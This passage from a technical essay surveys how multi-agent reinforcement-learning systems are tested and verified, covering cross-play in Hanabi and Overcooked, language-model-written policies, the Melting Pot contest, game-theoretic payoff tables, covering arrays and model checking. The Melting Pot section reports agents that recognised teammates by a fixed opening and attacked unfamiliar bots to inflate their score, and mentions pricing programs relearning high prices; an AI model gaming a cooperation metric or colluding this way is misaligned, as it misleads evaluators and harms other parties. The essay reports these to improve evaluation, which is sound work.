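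The outcome can depend on which agent takes which seat. At the full crossroads, two drivers who ignore the give-way rule collide if they are on neighbouring arms but not on opposite ones. A tester who recorded only "two rule-followers and two rule-breakers" would treat these as the same case.

The counts also leave out every policy that the tester does not have.

### Why separately trained partners clash

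*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing.

In one game, two agents score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and get a perfect score. Another pair does the same, but probably with a different lever. If a tester then pairs one agent from each, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever would have been the best choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but agents that train together avoid it because they can score higher with another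 lever.

The choice among the nine levers is a convention that works only if the partner shares it. Cross-play tests whether agents depend on such conventions by pairing policies from separate training runs.

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

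Other-play gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours during training, so that a pair cannot agree on a special meaning for blue. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a second training task, in which agents predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, raised it to 22.07. But other-play removes only conventions based on symmetries that the designer has listed. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which relabelling the colours does not prevent.

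### Programs written by language models

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much better cross-play from policies that language models had written as ordinary programs. They told each model to write a program that would work well with independently written partners, and gave it two hours to write the program and test it with copies of itself. The finished program then played without the model's help.

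One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players cook together. On one kitchen layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with agents from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 in both cases. On a layout where partners have to form a convention during the game, the programs scored 231 with copies of themselves and 218 with programs from other runs. Self-play agents scored 194 and −30. Programs written by different models also worked together better than agents from the best earlier method did with one another.

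These models learned from much of the same text, so they may default to similar ways of playing. That text may also have included descriptions of the game. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard layouts, and its programs beat every earlier method on them, so memorised solutions probably do not explain the result. A partner without this shared background might still be harder to work with.

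The instructions mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that would score highest with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and their scores with strangers.

### What does a good cross-play score establish?

Agents trained with the same method can share conventions that nobody else uses. The table shows average two-player Hanabi scores from Chirra and colleagues, who count a game as 0 if the players make too many mistakes. The Will-Hanabi bot follows conventions that human players have published.

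| Tested agents | With copies | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play that rewards varied actions | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the human conventions in the instructions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
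| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Rewarding varied actions during training almost closed the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and their scores with agents from other training runs, but it hardly improved their scores with the Will-Hanabi bot. A tester who looked only at cross-play between runs would have ranked this method first. Chirra and colleagues therefore call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient for playing well with unfamiliar partners.

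Tests with people gave similar results. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with each of two agents. The self-play agent averaged only 9.15 with people, though it had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people.

Cross-play between runs usually uses one team's code, whereas real partners come from different teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by varying details of the network and the training code. They trained eight agents with each of 11 versions of other-play for the card game Yokai. The average score was 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions, so the details made no clear difference. However, the study covers only one game and one method, and it excluded another 11 versions whose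 agents played poorly even with their training partners.

Cross-play can also miss an incompatible convention if it uses too few partners. Suppose one training run in ten settles on such a convention. A tester with eight randomly chosen partners has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of never encountering it, however many episodes each partner plays. The tester needs 29 partners to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once.

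### Hidden partners in Melting Pot

Testers can build a varied set of unfamiliar partners and keep them hidden from the agent's developers, instead of using more runs of the same method. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes Melting Pot, a test suite that does this with more than 50 game worlds and 250 test scenarios. Developers may train their agents in a world for as long as they like. Each scenario then places these agents with unfamiliar bots. The developers' agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The score is the average reward of the developers' agents alone.

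The designers make a bot by choosing a behaviour, training networks to produce it and, if necessary, combining them with a short script. In Clean Up, where players divide their time between cleaning a river and eating apples, one bot cleans only while others are cleaning. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, some bots cooperate until another player defects against them once, then retaliate for the rest of the game.

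Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* on a 2023 competition that used four of the worlds. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best earlier method on 51 hidden scenarios. The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of a learned policy.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes one team's agents in Territory, a world in which players claim walls and can attack one another. The agents started with a fixed sequence of moves. If a neighbour did not make the same moves, they treated it as a stranger and tried to attack it. Trivedi and colleagues found that many high-scoring teams' own agents did well while the unfamiliar bots earned little. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared its territory.

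The contest was meant to measure cooperation, but its score did not include the rewards of the unfamiliar bots. Agapiou and colleagues had already suggested recording these rewards as a second measure, which would have exposed the problem.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later analysed the results using the organisers' labels for the social skills each scenario required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. The top entries stood out most in scenarios that required none of the skills analysed. The labels were also unreliable. Of the 13 left after removing duplicates, six were not associated with lower scores, so the scenarios labelled as requiring those skills may not have been any harder.

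Hidden bots are useful only if they resemble the partners the agent will meet. Chirra and colleagues point out that varied or secret bots may not. The contest's hidden scenarios were variations on 22 published ones, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect they were too similar. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers a successor contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar partners.

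### Payoff tables over trained policies

Melting Pot's designers decide which partners to include. Empirical game-theoretic analysis instead tries to work out which policies people would choose to deploy. The tester collects a set of policies, runs every combination of them many times, and records each policy's average reward in each one in a table. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives the example of an auction with three bidders and three bidding strategies. The table has 27 entries, but the tester only needs to run ten combinations because the bidders are interchangeable.

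The tester then looks for stable line-ups, or Nash equilibria, in which no owner could gain by switching to another policy in the table. In the auction, one stable line-up has all three bidders using the same strategy. If owners choose policies for their own benefit, an agent is more likely to meet stable line-ups than unstable ones, so the tester can concentrate on them.

This assumes the table includes the policies owners would want. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) describes a check based on regret, which here means the most any player could gain by switching to a strategy outside the table. To estimate it, a tester can train a new policy against a stable line-up. If the new policy earns much more than the old ones, the tester adds it to the table and looks for stable line-ups again.

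The table soon becomes too large to fill. With 15 interchangeable agents and 15 policies, there are 77.6 million line-ups, which would take more than two years to test at one second each. In *Approximate Strategic Reasoning through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues proposed replacing the full game with a smaller one in which each player controls several agents. For eight agents and ten policies, a game with four players who each control two agents needs only 715 line-ups. However, each player's two agents always switch policies together, so the table cannot show whether one agent would gain by switching alone.

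In *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, Wiedenbeck and Wellman reduce the number of line-ups to test by scoring one agent at a time while the other players in a smaller game control the remaining agents. With ten policies and eight seats, the smallest version places the scored policy in one seat and copies of a single policy in the other seven, which requires 10 × 10 = 100 line-ups.

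None of these 100 line-ups contains three different policies, so they may make strangers look easier to work with than they are. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, three different agents find it harder to cooperate than a team made up of two copies of one agent and one stranger.

Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, keep the full game but run only a tiny fraction of the line-ups, and train a neural network to estimate the remaining payoffs. This works if untested line-ups behave like the tested ones. If a network were trained only on runs with one, two or three cars at the crossroads, nothing in its training data would show that a fourth car would block the crossroads.

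### Covering every pair or triple

A covering array is a list of tests in which every small combination of choices occurs at least once. If the array covers pairs, then for any two seats and any two policies, at least one test has those policies in those seats. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example in which 10 tests cover every pair of choices in a system with 81 configurations.

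The savings are much larger for bigger groups. Suppose there are eleven policies, numbered 0 to 10, and eight seats, numbered 0 to 7. For each pair of numbers a and b from 0 to 10, the tester runs a line-up in which seat j gets policy

a + bj (mod 11),

meaning the remainder after dividing a + bj by 11. This makes 121 tests. If the tester wants policy x in seat i and policy y in seat j, then b(j − i) must equal y − x (mod 11). Because 11 is prime, exactly one value of b satisfies this, and it determines a. Every pair therefore occurs exactly once in 121 tests, although there are 214 million ordered line-ups. Adding a term cj² gives 1,331 tests that cover every triple.

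According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), research on real software suggests that testing all pairs would find about 70 per cent of faults and testing all triples about 90 per cent. Combinations of six were enough to find every fault in the systems examined. Failures in learned policies may depend on larger combinations than faults in ordinary software do.

Triple coverage can miss a failure, as the crossroads example shows. A tester can cover all triples with eight of the 16 joint states, the four with one car and the four with three. For any three arms, each of the eight combinations of occupied and empty occurs in exactly one of these tests. All eight tests pass, so the tester reaches 100 per cent coverage of triples without seeing the blocked junction.

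Another set of eight tests consists of the empty junction, the six ways to place two cars, and the full junction. This set also covers every triple and finds the failure, but a tester aiming only for triple coverage would have no reason to prefer it. Only four-way coverage guarantees that the tester will find the block, and with four arms that means running all 16 combinations.

Pair coverage works better for collisions between drivers who ignore the rule. Suppose every arm has a car, and each driver either follows the rule or sets off at once. Two neighbouring rule-breakers collide whatever the other drivers do, so any set of tests that covers all pairs finds the collision.

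*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) notes that a failed test doesn't show which combination of agents caused the failure. A group of eight contains 28 pairs and 56 triples, so the tester has to replace one agent at a time and run the group again. The same paper recommends testing components exhaustively and the whole system more sparsely. This saves money, but in the crossroads example only the whole system fails, and it would get the fewest tests.

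A tester can use covering arrays without knowing how common each partner will be, but must assume that future partners are already on the list and that any failure depends on only a few partners.

### Partners that adapt to the agent

Some partners react to the tested agent without changing their policies. The bots that retaliate after one defection, for example, always follow the same rule, but their behaviour depends on what they remember. Tests with such partners remain valid if the tests run long enough. An agent that defects by mistake in 1 per cent of encounters has about a 10 per cent chance of provoking one of these bots within ten encounters and about a 63 per cent chance within a hundred.

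Some partners change their policies after meeting the agent, because they keep learning or because their owners retrain them. For example, the winning rules in the Melting Pot contest are public, so a rival could program its agents to make the same opening moves, and the winner's agents would mistake them for teammates. The contest result does not measure how well the rules would work against such a rival.

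Adaptation can also make partners cooperate when they shouldn't. For example, after a change of partner, the pricing programs learned to charge high prices again, which a short cross-play test would have missed.

To test how an agent copes with partners that adapt, a tester can freeze the agent and record its score while its partners learn. Training the partners for their own reward shows how they might behave if their owners were self-interested, while training them to defeat the agent shows something closer to the worst case. When several partners learn at once, their policies may cycle, so the tester should record results throughout training and not just at the end.

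The set of test partners also has to change over time. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite with about 85 scenarios and proposed turning newly trained agents into bots for later tests. Testers should also keep the old bots, because an agent retrained for new partners may no longer work with earlier ones.

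## What can be proved about a simplified model of the group?

A proof can cover every episode, including those that nobody tested, but a whole group usually has far too many joint states to analyse directly. Researchers therefore often prove something about an abstraction, a smaller model that merges many joint states, agents or policies into one. Whether the result also holds for the real group depends on what the model leaves out.

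### When does a proof carry over?

A simplified model, or abstraction, is sound for a property if proving that the model has the property also proves that the group has it. If the property is that something bad, such as a collision, never happens, the model is sound if it allows everything the group can do, because a collision that is impossible in the model is then also impossible in the group. The model may also allow things the group cannot do, so it can produce false alarms.

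For example, a tester could model only the south and east cars at the crossroads, and let the other two arms be occupied or empty at any step. The south car waits as long as the east arm is occupied, whatever happens elsewhere, so the two cars never enter in the same step. The same is true of the other neighbouring pairs, and opposite cars that go straight never meet. The two-car model is therefore enough to prove that none of the four cars collide.

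The same model cannot be used to prove that every car gets across. The east car waits while the north arm is occupied, and the model allows that arm to stay occupied for ever. This is a false alarm when there are three cars, but with four the east car really can wait for ever.

An approximation resembles the group but may rule out some of what the group can do. Suppose the tester replaces the north car with statistics from recorded runs. The car left in some of those runs, so the model gives it some chance of leaving at each step. However small that chance is, the north arm eventually empties, and the tester can prove that the east car in the model gets across. At the real junction with four cars, the east car never gets across, because the north car is waiting for the west car, which is waiting for the south car. The statistics leave out the north car's dependence on the other cars.

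### Merging states without changing the answer

Some abstractions match the original so closely that they cause no false alarms. In a bisimulation, every move in the original has a counterpart in the model with the same probabilities, and vice versa. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) proves that two Markov games related in this way satisfy the same formulas in a certain logic. The logic can express "robot 1 is caught with a probability below 15 per cent", but not statements about the next step or a deadline.

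The algorithm first groups joint states by which of the listed facts are true in them. If one state in a group allows a move that another cannot match, the algorithm splits the group. It repeats this until no group needs splitting.

In one example, three robots collect six flags in a building with cameras. The robots have about 820 million joint states, compared with about 15,000 for one robot. A robot that crosses between one hall and the room next to it has a 6, 12 or 18 per cent chance of being caught, depending on how it moves. The model for the safety check always uses the highest figure, 18 per cent, so its limits on captures hold however the robots move.

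El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans in the small model, and only one met all their requirements. They then trained neural policies while a program called a shield blocked every action outside that plan. In the model, the probability of capture was 29.7 per cent for robot 2 and 17.6 per cent for robot 3. In tests, the cameras caught robot 2 in 11.8 per cent of episodes and robot 3 in 5.2 per cent.

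The proof applies only while the shield is active, and the researchers switched the shield off for these tests. Under the plan, robot 1 always reaches the goal. Without the shield, no camera ever caught it, but it reached the goal in only 98.6 per cent of episodes. El Mqirmi and colleagues suspect that the robots rarely saw a teammate get caught during training, so they did not fully learn how to continue the plan afterwards.

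### Counting identical agents

If several agents follow the same policy and are interchangeable, a tester can ignore which one is which and treat joint states that differ only by swapping agents as one state. This merging is a bisimulation, so it loses nothing, but it reduces the number of joint states by at most a factor of n!, the number of ways to order n agents.

For seven drones, the number of joint states falls by a factor of 7!, or 5,040. If only the drones' positions on the 20 × 20 grid matter, checking every joint state at a billion a second takes four days instead of 52 years. If velocities and messages matter too, the number of joint states falls from 4.4 × 10³⁹ to about 9 × 10³⁵, and checking them all would still take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

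States can be merged only if the agents also affect one another in the same way in each. The cars at the crossroads follow the same rule, but they are not fully interchangeable, because two cars on neighbouring arms behave differently from two on opposite arms. A tester can therefore merge only states that are rotations of one another, which reduces the 16 joint states to six: no car, one car, two neighbouring cars, two opposite cars, three cars and four cars.

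### Counting agents in each mode

A tester can save much more by describing each agent only by a mode. Suppose a drone is always searching, approaching a target, returning or charging, and the model records only how many drones are in each mode. For n drones and k modes, the number of combinations is

(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!).

A model that records only how many drones are in each of four modes has 120 possible states for seven drones and 176,851 for a hundred. Recording which drone is in which mode would raise the count for a hundred drones to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

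Most of this reduction comes from leaving out positions. To stay sound, the model has to allow every change that is possible under some arrangement of the drones. If drones start charging one at a time, and only when fewer than three are already charging, the model is still enough to prove that no more than three ever charge at once. But it can't rule out a collision, because it doesn't include the positions of two approaching drones.

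Even these counts grow with the number of agents. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Lomuscio and Pirovano that avoids this growth. The model follows a few agents individually and records which states the others are in, but not how many are in each. With two drones followed individually and four modes, there are at most 4² × 2⁴ = 256 combinations for a group of any size. However, the model does not distinguish one drone charging from fifty, so it cannot be used to prove that at most three charge at once.

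### When a few agents settle the question for any number

A cutoff is a group size with the following property: if groups up to that size are safe, then larger groups are safe too.

Suppose robots share a one-lane tunnel. A robot may enter only while it holds the tunnel's single key, and it puts the key back on a hook when it leaves. If two robots in a group of fifty could be in the tunnel together, they could also make the same moves without the other 48, because the others could only have kept the key from them. So if a check of two robots shows that they can never be in the tunnel together, the same is true of any two robots in a group of fifty.

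The cutoff depends on the property being checked. Suppose a robot that has just used the tunnel must let another robot go next. With two robots waiting, each gets every other turn. With three, two of them can alternate forever while the third never gets in. Two robots are therefore enough to check for collisions, but not to check that every robot gets through.

Some groups have no useful cutoff. On the ring of 20 places from the section on failure search, the robots block one another only when the ring is full, so a group of 19 robots would still pass the check.

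Such arguments are harder to make for trained policies. The proof for the tunnel assumes that extra robots only ever keep others out. A robot controlled by a neural network might behave quite differently when it detects a third robot, so a tester would first have to prove that it does not.

### Treating a large group as a crowd

Mean-field models describe a group by the share of agents in each state. They require the agents to be interchangeable and to affect one another only through these shares. Garrido-Merchán explains how to compute a stable outcome. The researcher fixes the shares at each time step, trains one policy against them, simulates the population with that policy to get new shares, and repeats. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of agents, but the process does not always converge.

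In a finite group of n agents, an agent can gain a little by departing from the resulting policy. Under certain smoothness conditions, this gain is at most a constant divided by √n. The constant depends on the problem. With a constant of 1, the bound is 0.316 for 10 agents, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Garrido-Merchán points out that most benchmarks use between 2 and 25 agents, where the bound is about as large as the whole range of payoffs and so guarantees nothing.

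The bound also limits how much an agent could gain, but it doesn't limit how often the group fails. Suppose ten drones each choose at random between two charging stations with six places each. In the mean-field model, half the drones go to each station, so every drone has a place. In the actual group of ten, at least seven drones choose the same station and overcrowd it 34 per cent of the time. With 1,000 drones and 600 places at each station, the chance of overcrowding is less than one in a billion.

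Mean-field models are therefore useful for crowding in large populations. They are less useful for collisions, because a crash between two of 1,000 drones changes the shares by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Copying neural policies into decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal simplify both the policies and the group. They use a model checker, which is a program that works through the states a model can reach and calculates the probability of an event. To apply it to their search drones, they took four steps:

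1. They recorded 100,000 decisions by the trained networks and described each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. They trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and ends with an action. In teams of five, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of new decisions, and in teams of seven on 96.8 per cent. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed on 78.2 per cent.
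3. They translated the trees into a model for the model checker PRISM. They did this for two drones at a time and replaced the others with statistics from 1,000 more simulated episodes. These statistics describe how drones move in 48 kinds of situation, which depend on the area of the grid, the number of neighbours and the distance to them.
4. They added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs.

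The last step relies on the union bound,

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(this pair collides).

This inequality holds even if the collisions are related. For the 21 pairs in a team of seven drones, the sum was 0.41 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent in simulation. For three drones, the sum was 0.12 per cent, and checking the whole team at once gave 0.10 per cent. The calculation for seven drones took 3 hours and 46 minutes.

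The union bound becomes less useful as the team grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if each pair had a 0.03 per cent chance of colliding, the sum would be 1.35 per cent. This exceeds Farooq and Iqbal's limit of 1 per cent, even though the true probability of any collision might be below it.

### Is the collision rate proved to be below 1 per cent?

The worst-case result for seven drones is 2.09 per cent, although Farooq and Iqbal say it stays well below 1 per cent. They put the error from the neighbour statistics at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, which makes 1.68 points for the 21 pairs, and this has to be added to the 0.41 per cent. The total would stay within 1 per cent only if the error per pair were at most 0.028 points.

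The figure of 0.08 is doubtful because it is larger than the collision probability of any pair, which was between 0.008 and 0.042 per cent. It appears to be the change, in percentage points, in the whole team's collision probability when the researchers used half as many recorded episodes. If so, multiplying it by 21 overstates the error, but a change between two samples is not an upper limit on the error.

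The trees add another error. With 97.9 per cent agreement, a drone's tree and network differ on about four decisions in a 200-step episode, or about 21 for a team of five. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case formula multiplies the number of steps by the rate of disagreement, which adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the collision probability. They acknowledge that this result is vacuous, because no probability can exceed 1. The trees would have to agree with the networks on more than 99.996 per cent of decisions for Farooq and Iqbal's five-drone estimate of 0.3 per cent to stay below 1 per cent once the formula's error is added.

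In practice, the match was much better than the worst case. When Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original five-drone networks for 10,000 episodes, 0.2 per cent (±0.09 percentage points) ended in a collision. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain why the collision estimates were close. But 68 per cent occurred when a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range. The estimates were further apart for tasks that need more coordination. The estimate based on the trees was that the team would find all three targets in 43.8 per cent of episodes, but the networks did so in 48.2 per cent.

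Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a proof about the original networks. The evidence about those networks comes from the simulation, which would show a collision rate below 1 per cent even if no trees had been built. Engineers can also read the trees' rules and rerun the check for different starting positions.

The model's 0.8 per cent probability of deadlock needs more caution, because the published comparison with the networks covers only six of the 18 properties, and deadlock is not one of them. At the crossroads, replacing just one car with statistics made a permanent block disappear.

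Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing each estimated probability with a range and calculating the worst case. They expect this to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent. The change would account for the limited data about neighbours, but not for the differences between the trees and the networks.

### Checking the trained networks directly

A tester can avoid these errors by giving the model checker the networks themselves. Gross does this for agents that take turns, using the search through reachable states described earlier and including whose turn it is in the state. Gross and colleagues do the same for agents that act simultaneously. The table shows some of the groups they checked.

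| Group | Agents | States reached | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game, in turns | 100 | 100 | 5 minutes | Agent 1 never loses |
| End of a Pokémon battle, in turns | 2 | 6,720 | 7 minutes | One agent uses its healing item with a probability of 65% |
| Coin collecting, in turns | 3 | 199 | 47 seconds | Agents collide with a probability of 36% |
| Factory scheduling, simultaneous | 4 | 11,629 | 2 hours 20 minutes | The agents finish all jobs with a probability of 58% |

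This approach keeps the interactions between the agents, so it can find failures that occur only when the agents act together. The number of agents alone is a poor predictor of how hard the check is. Checking a model of 100 gamblers was manageable because they reached only 100 states, whereas the check of a full Pokémon battle between two agents was still unfinished after 24 hours.

The largest group with simultaneous moves had 18 agents seated round a table, each sharing forks with its neighbours. The software went through every joint action in each state, and 18 agents with two actions each have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 joint actions. A better program might avoid this, since a deterministic joint policy chooses only one joint action in each state.

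The method simplifies each random policy into one that always takes the most probable action. A policy that plays rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 35 per cent and scissors 25 per cent would become one that always plays rock, which behaves very differently. The method also assumes that the policies have no memory and that an accurate model of the environment is available.

Small errors in that model can change the result of the check. With three agents at the table, the check found no failures, but when Gross and colleagues let an attacker change each observation by up to 0.1, the agents were certain to fail. A filter meant to remove such changes did not help, and it made the agents fail even without an attack.

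### Policies with memory

If the policies have memory, the tester also has to know what the memory can contain. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates this with a method called RNN-ProVe. During the agents' training, the method records the contents of each agent's memory together with the state of the environment. It uses these records to train a classifier to recognise which contents can occur in a given state. It then generates random contents, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to an unwanted action.

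The classifier makes RNN-ProVe's estimate much more accurate. For a single agent on a 4 × 4 grid, an exact calculation showed that 1.44 per cent of the possible memory contents led to a collision. RNN-ProVe's estimate was 1.42 per cent with the classifier but 23.87 per cent without it, because most random memory contents could never occur. The exact method took almost four minutes on this grid and did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid, while RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second on both.

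In the multi-agent test, two agents had to push a box together. An agent violated the rule if it was in front of the box and did not push. The estimated violation rate was 1.18 per cent on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73 per cent on a 20 × 20 grid. At 99 per cent confidence, the margins of error were 1.76 and 2.12 points, so the true rates could be as low as zero or as high as 2.94 and 3.85 per cent respectively.

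These are shares of possible memory contents, not of episodes, so contents that arise once in a million episodes can count as much as contents that arise in every episode. The classifier's mistakes may also matter more than its accuracy of at least 99.95 per cent on the smaller grid suggests. It accepted 41,061 of a million random samples. If it misclassified 0.05 per cent of the million, up to 500 of the accepted samples could be impossible. That is 1.2 per cent of those accepted, which is as large as the estimated violation rate.

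### Checking the agents one by one

Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately and report the failure rate of the worse one, which can understate how often the team fails. Suppose each of the two agents fails to push in 1.18 per cent of cases. The box then gets stuck in 1.18 per cent of cases if they always fail together, and in 2.36 per cent if they never do. If ten agents each fail independently in 1 per cent of cases, at least one fails in 9.6 per cent of cases.

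The survey by Marzari and colleagues also counts a team violation only when some agent's own policy breaks the rule. Teammates affect the result indirectly, by influencing which memories an agent can have, but the definition doesn't cover the combined effects of individually allowed actions.

If two drivers make way for an ambulance by pulling over to opposite sides, they may block the road, even though either action alone is fine. A tester could forbid the combination instead of a single action, but would then need to know which memories the drivers can have at the same time. If each driver has 1,000 possible memories, there are a million pairs, many of which may never occur. Including them all would be sound but could cause many false alarms.

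Checking agents separately is enough if the team's rule is a list of individual rules, such as "no drone flies above 100 metres". It can also be enough if the individual rules together imply what the team needs. In that case, the tester proves that each policy obeys its own rule and that any agents obeying these rules are safe together. The second proof does not involve the neural networks. At the crossroads, the rule "never enter while the arm to your right is occupied" is enough to prove that cars going straight on never collide.

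This kind of compositional proof can fail if the agents' guarantees depend on one another. At the crossroads, each car's guarantee is that it will cross if the car on its right does. With three cars, one has an empty arm on its right, so it can cross first and the others follow in turn. With four cars, each guarantee depends on the next in a ring, so no car ever moves, even though all four guarantees are true.

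### Which interactions does each simplification remove?

| Simplification | What it leaves out | Example of the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring which identical agent is which | Nothing that affects the result, if the agents are interchangeable | The crossroads still blocks |
| Counting agents in each mode | Where the agents are and who is near whom | The model cannot rule out a collision |
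| Checking only up to a cutoff | Effects that appear only in larger groups, if the cutoff is wrong | A third robot never gets into the tunnel |
| Mean-field model | Chance differences and encounters between individuals | Seven of ten drones choose the same charging station |
| Pairs with sampled neighbours | How the neighbours' behaviour depends on the pair | The ring of waiting cars disappears |
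| Decision trees | Decisions on which the tree and the network differ | The networks find all the targets more often than the trees predict |
| Checking agents one by one | What allowed actions do in combination | Two cars pull over to opposite sides |

A proof can be sound even if the model leaves something out. A model that counts drones by mode can stay sound by allowing every possible arrangement, but it then fails to prove some things that are true. A model that uses sampled neighbours or decision trees may instead seem safe when the group is not.

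A tester can check for this risk by building a small group with a known joint failure, such as four cars that each give way to the right, and simplifying it in the same way as the real group. If the failure disappears from the simplified model, then finding no failures in the model of the real group does not rule out failures of that kind.
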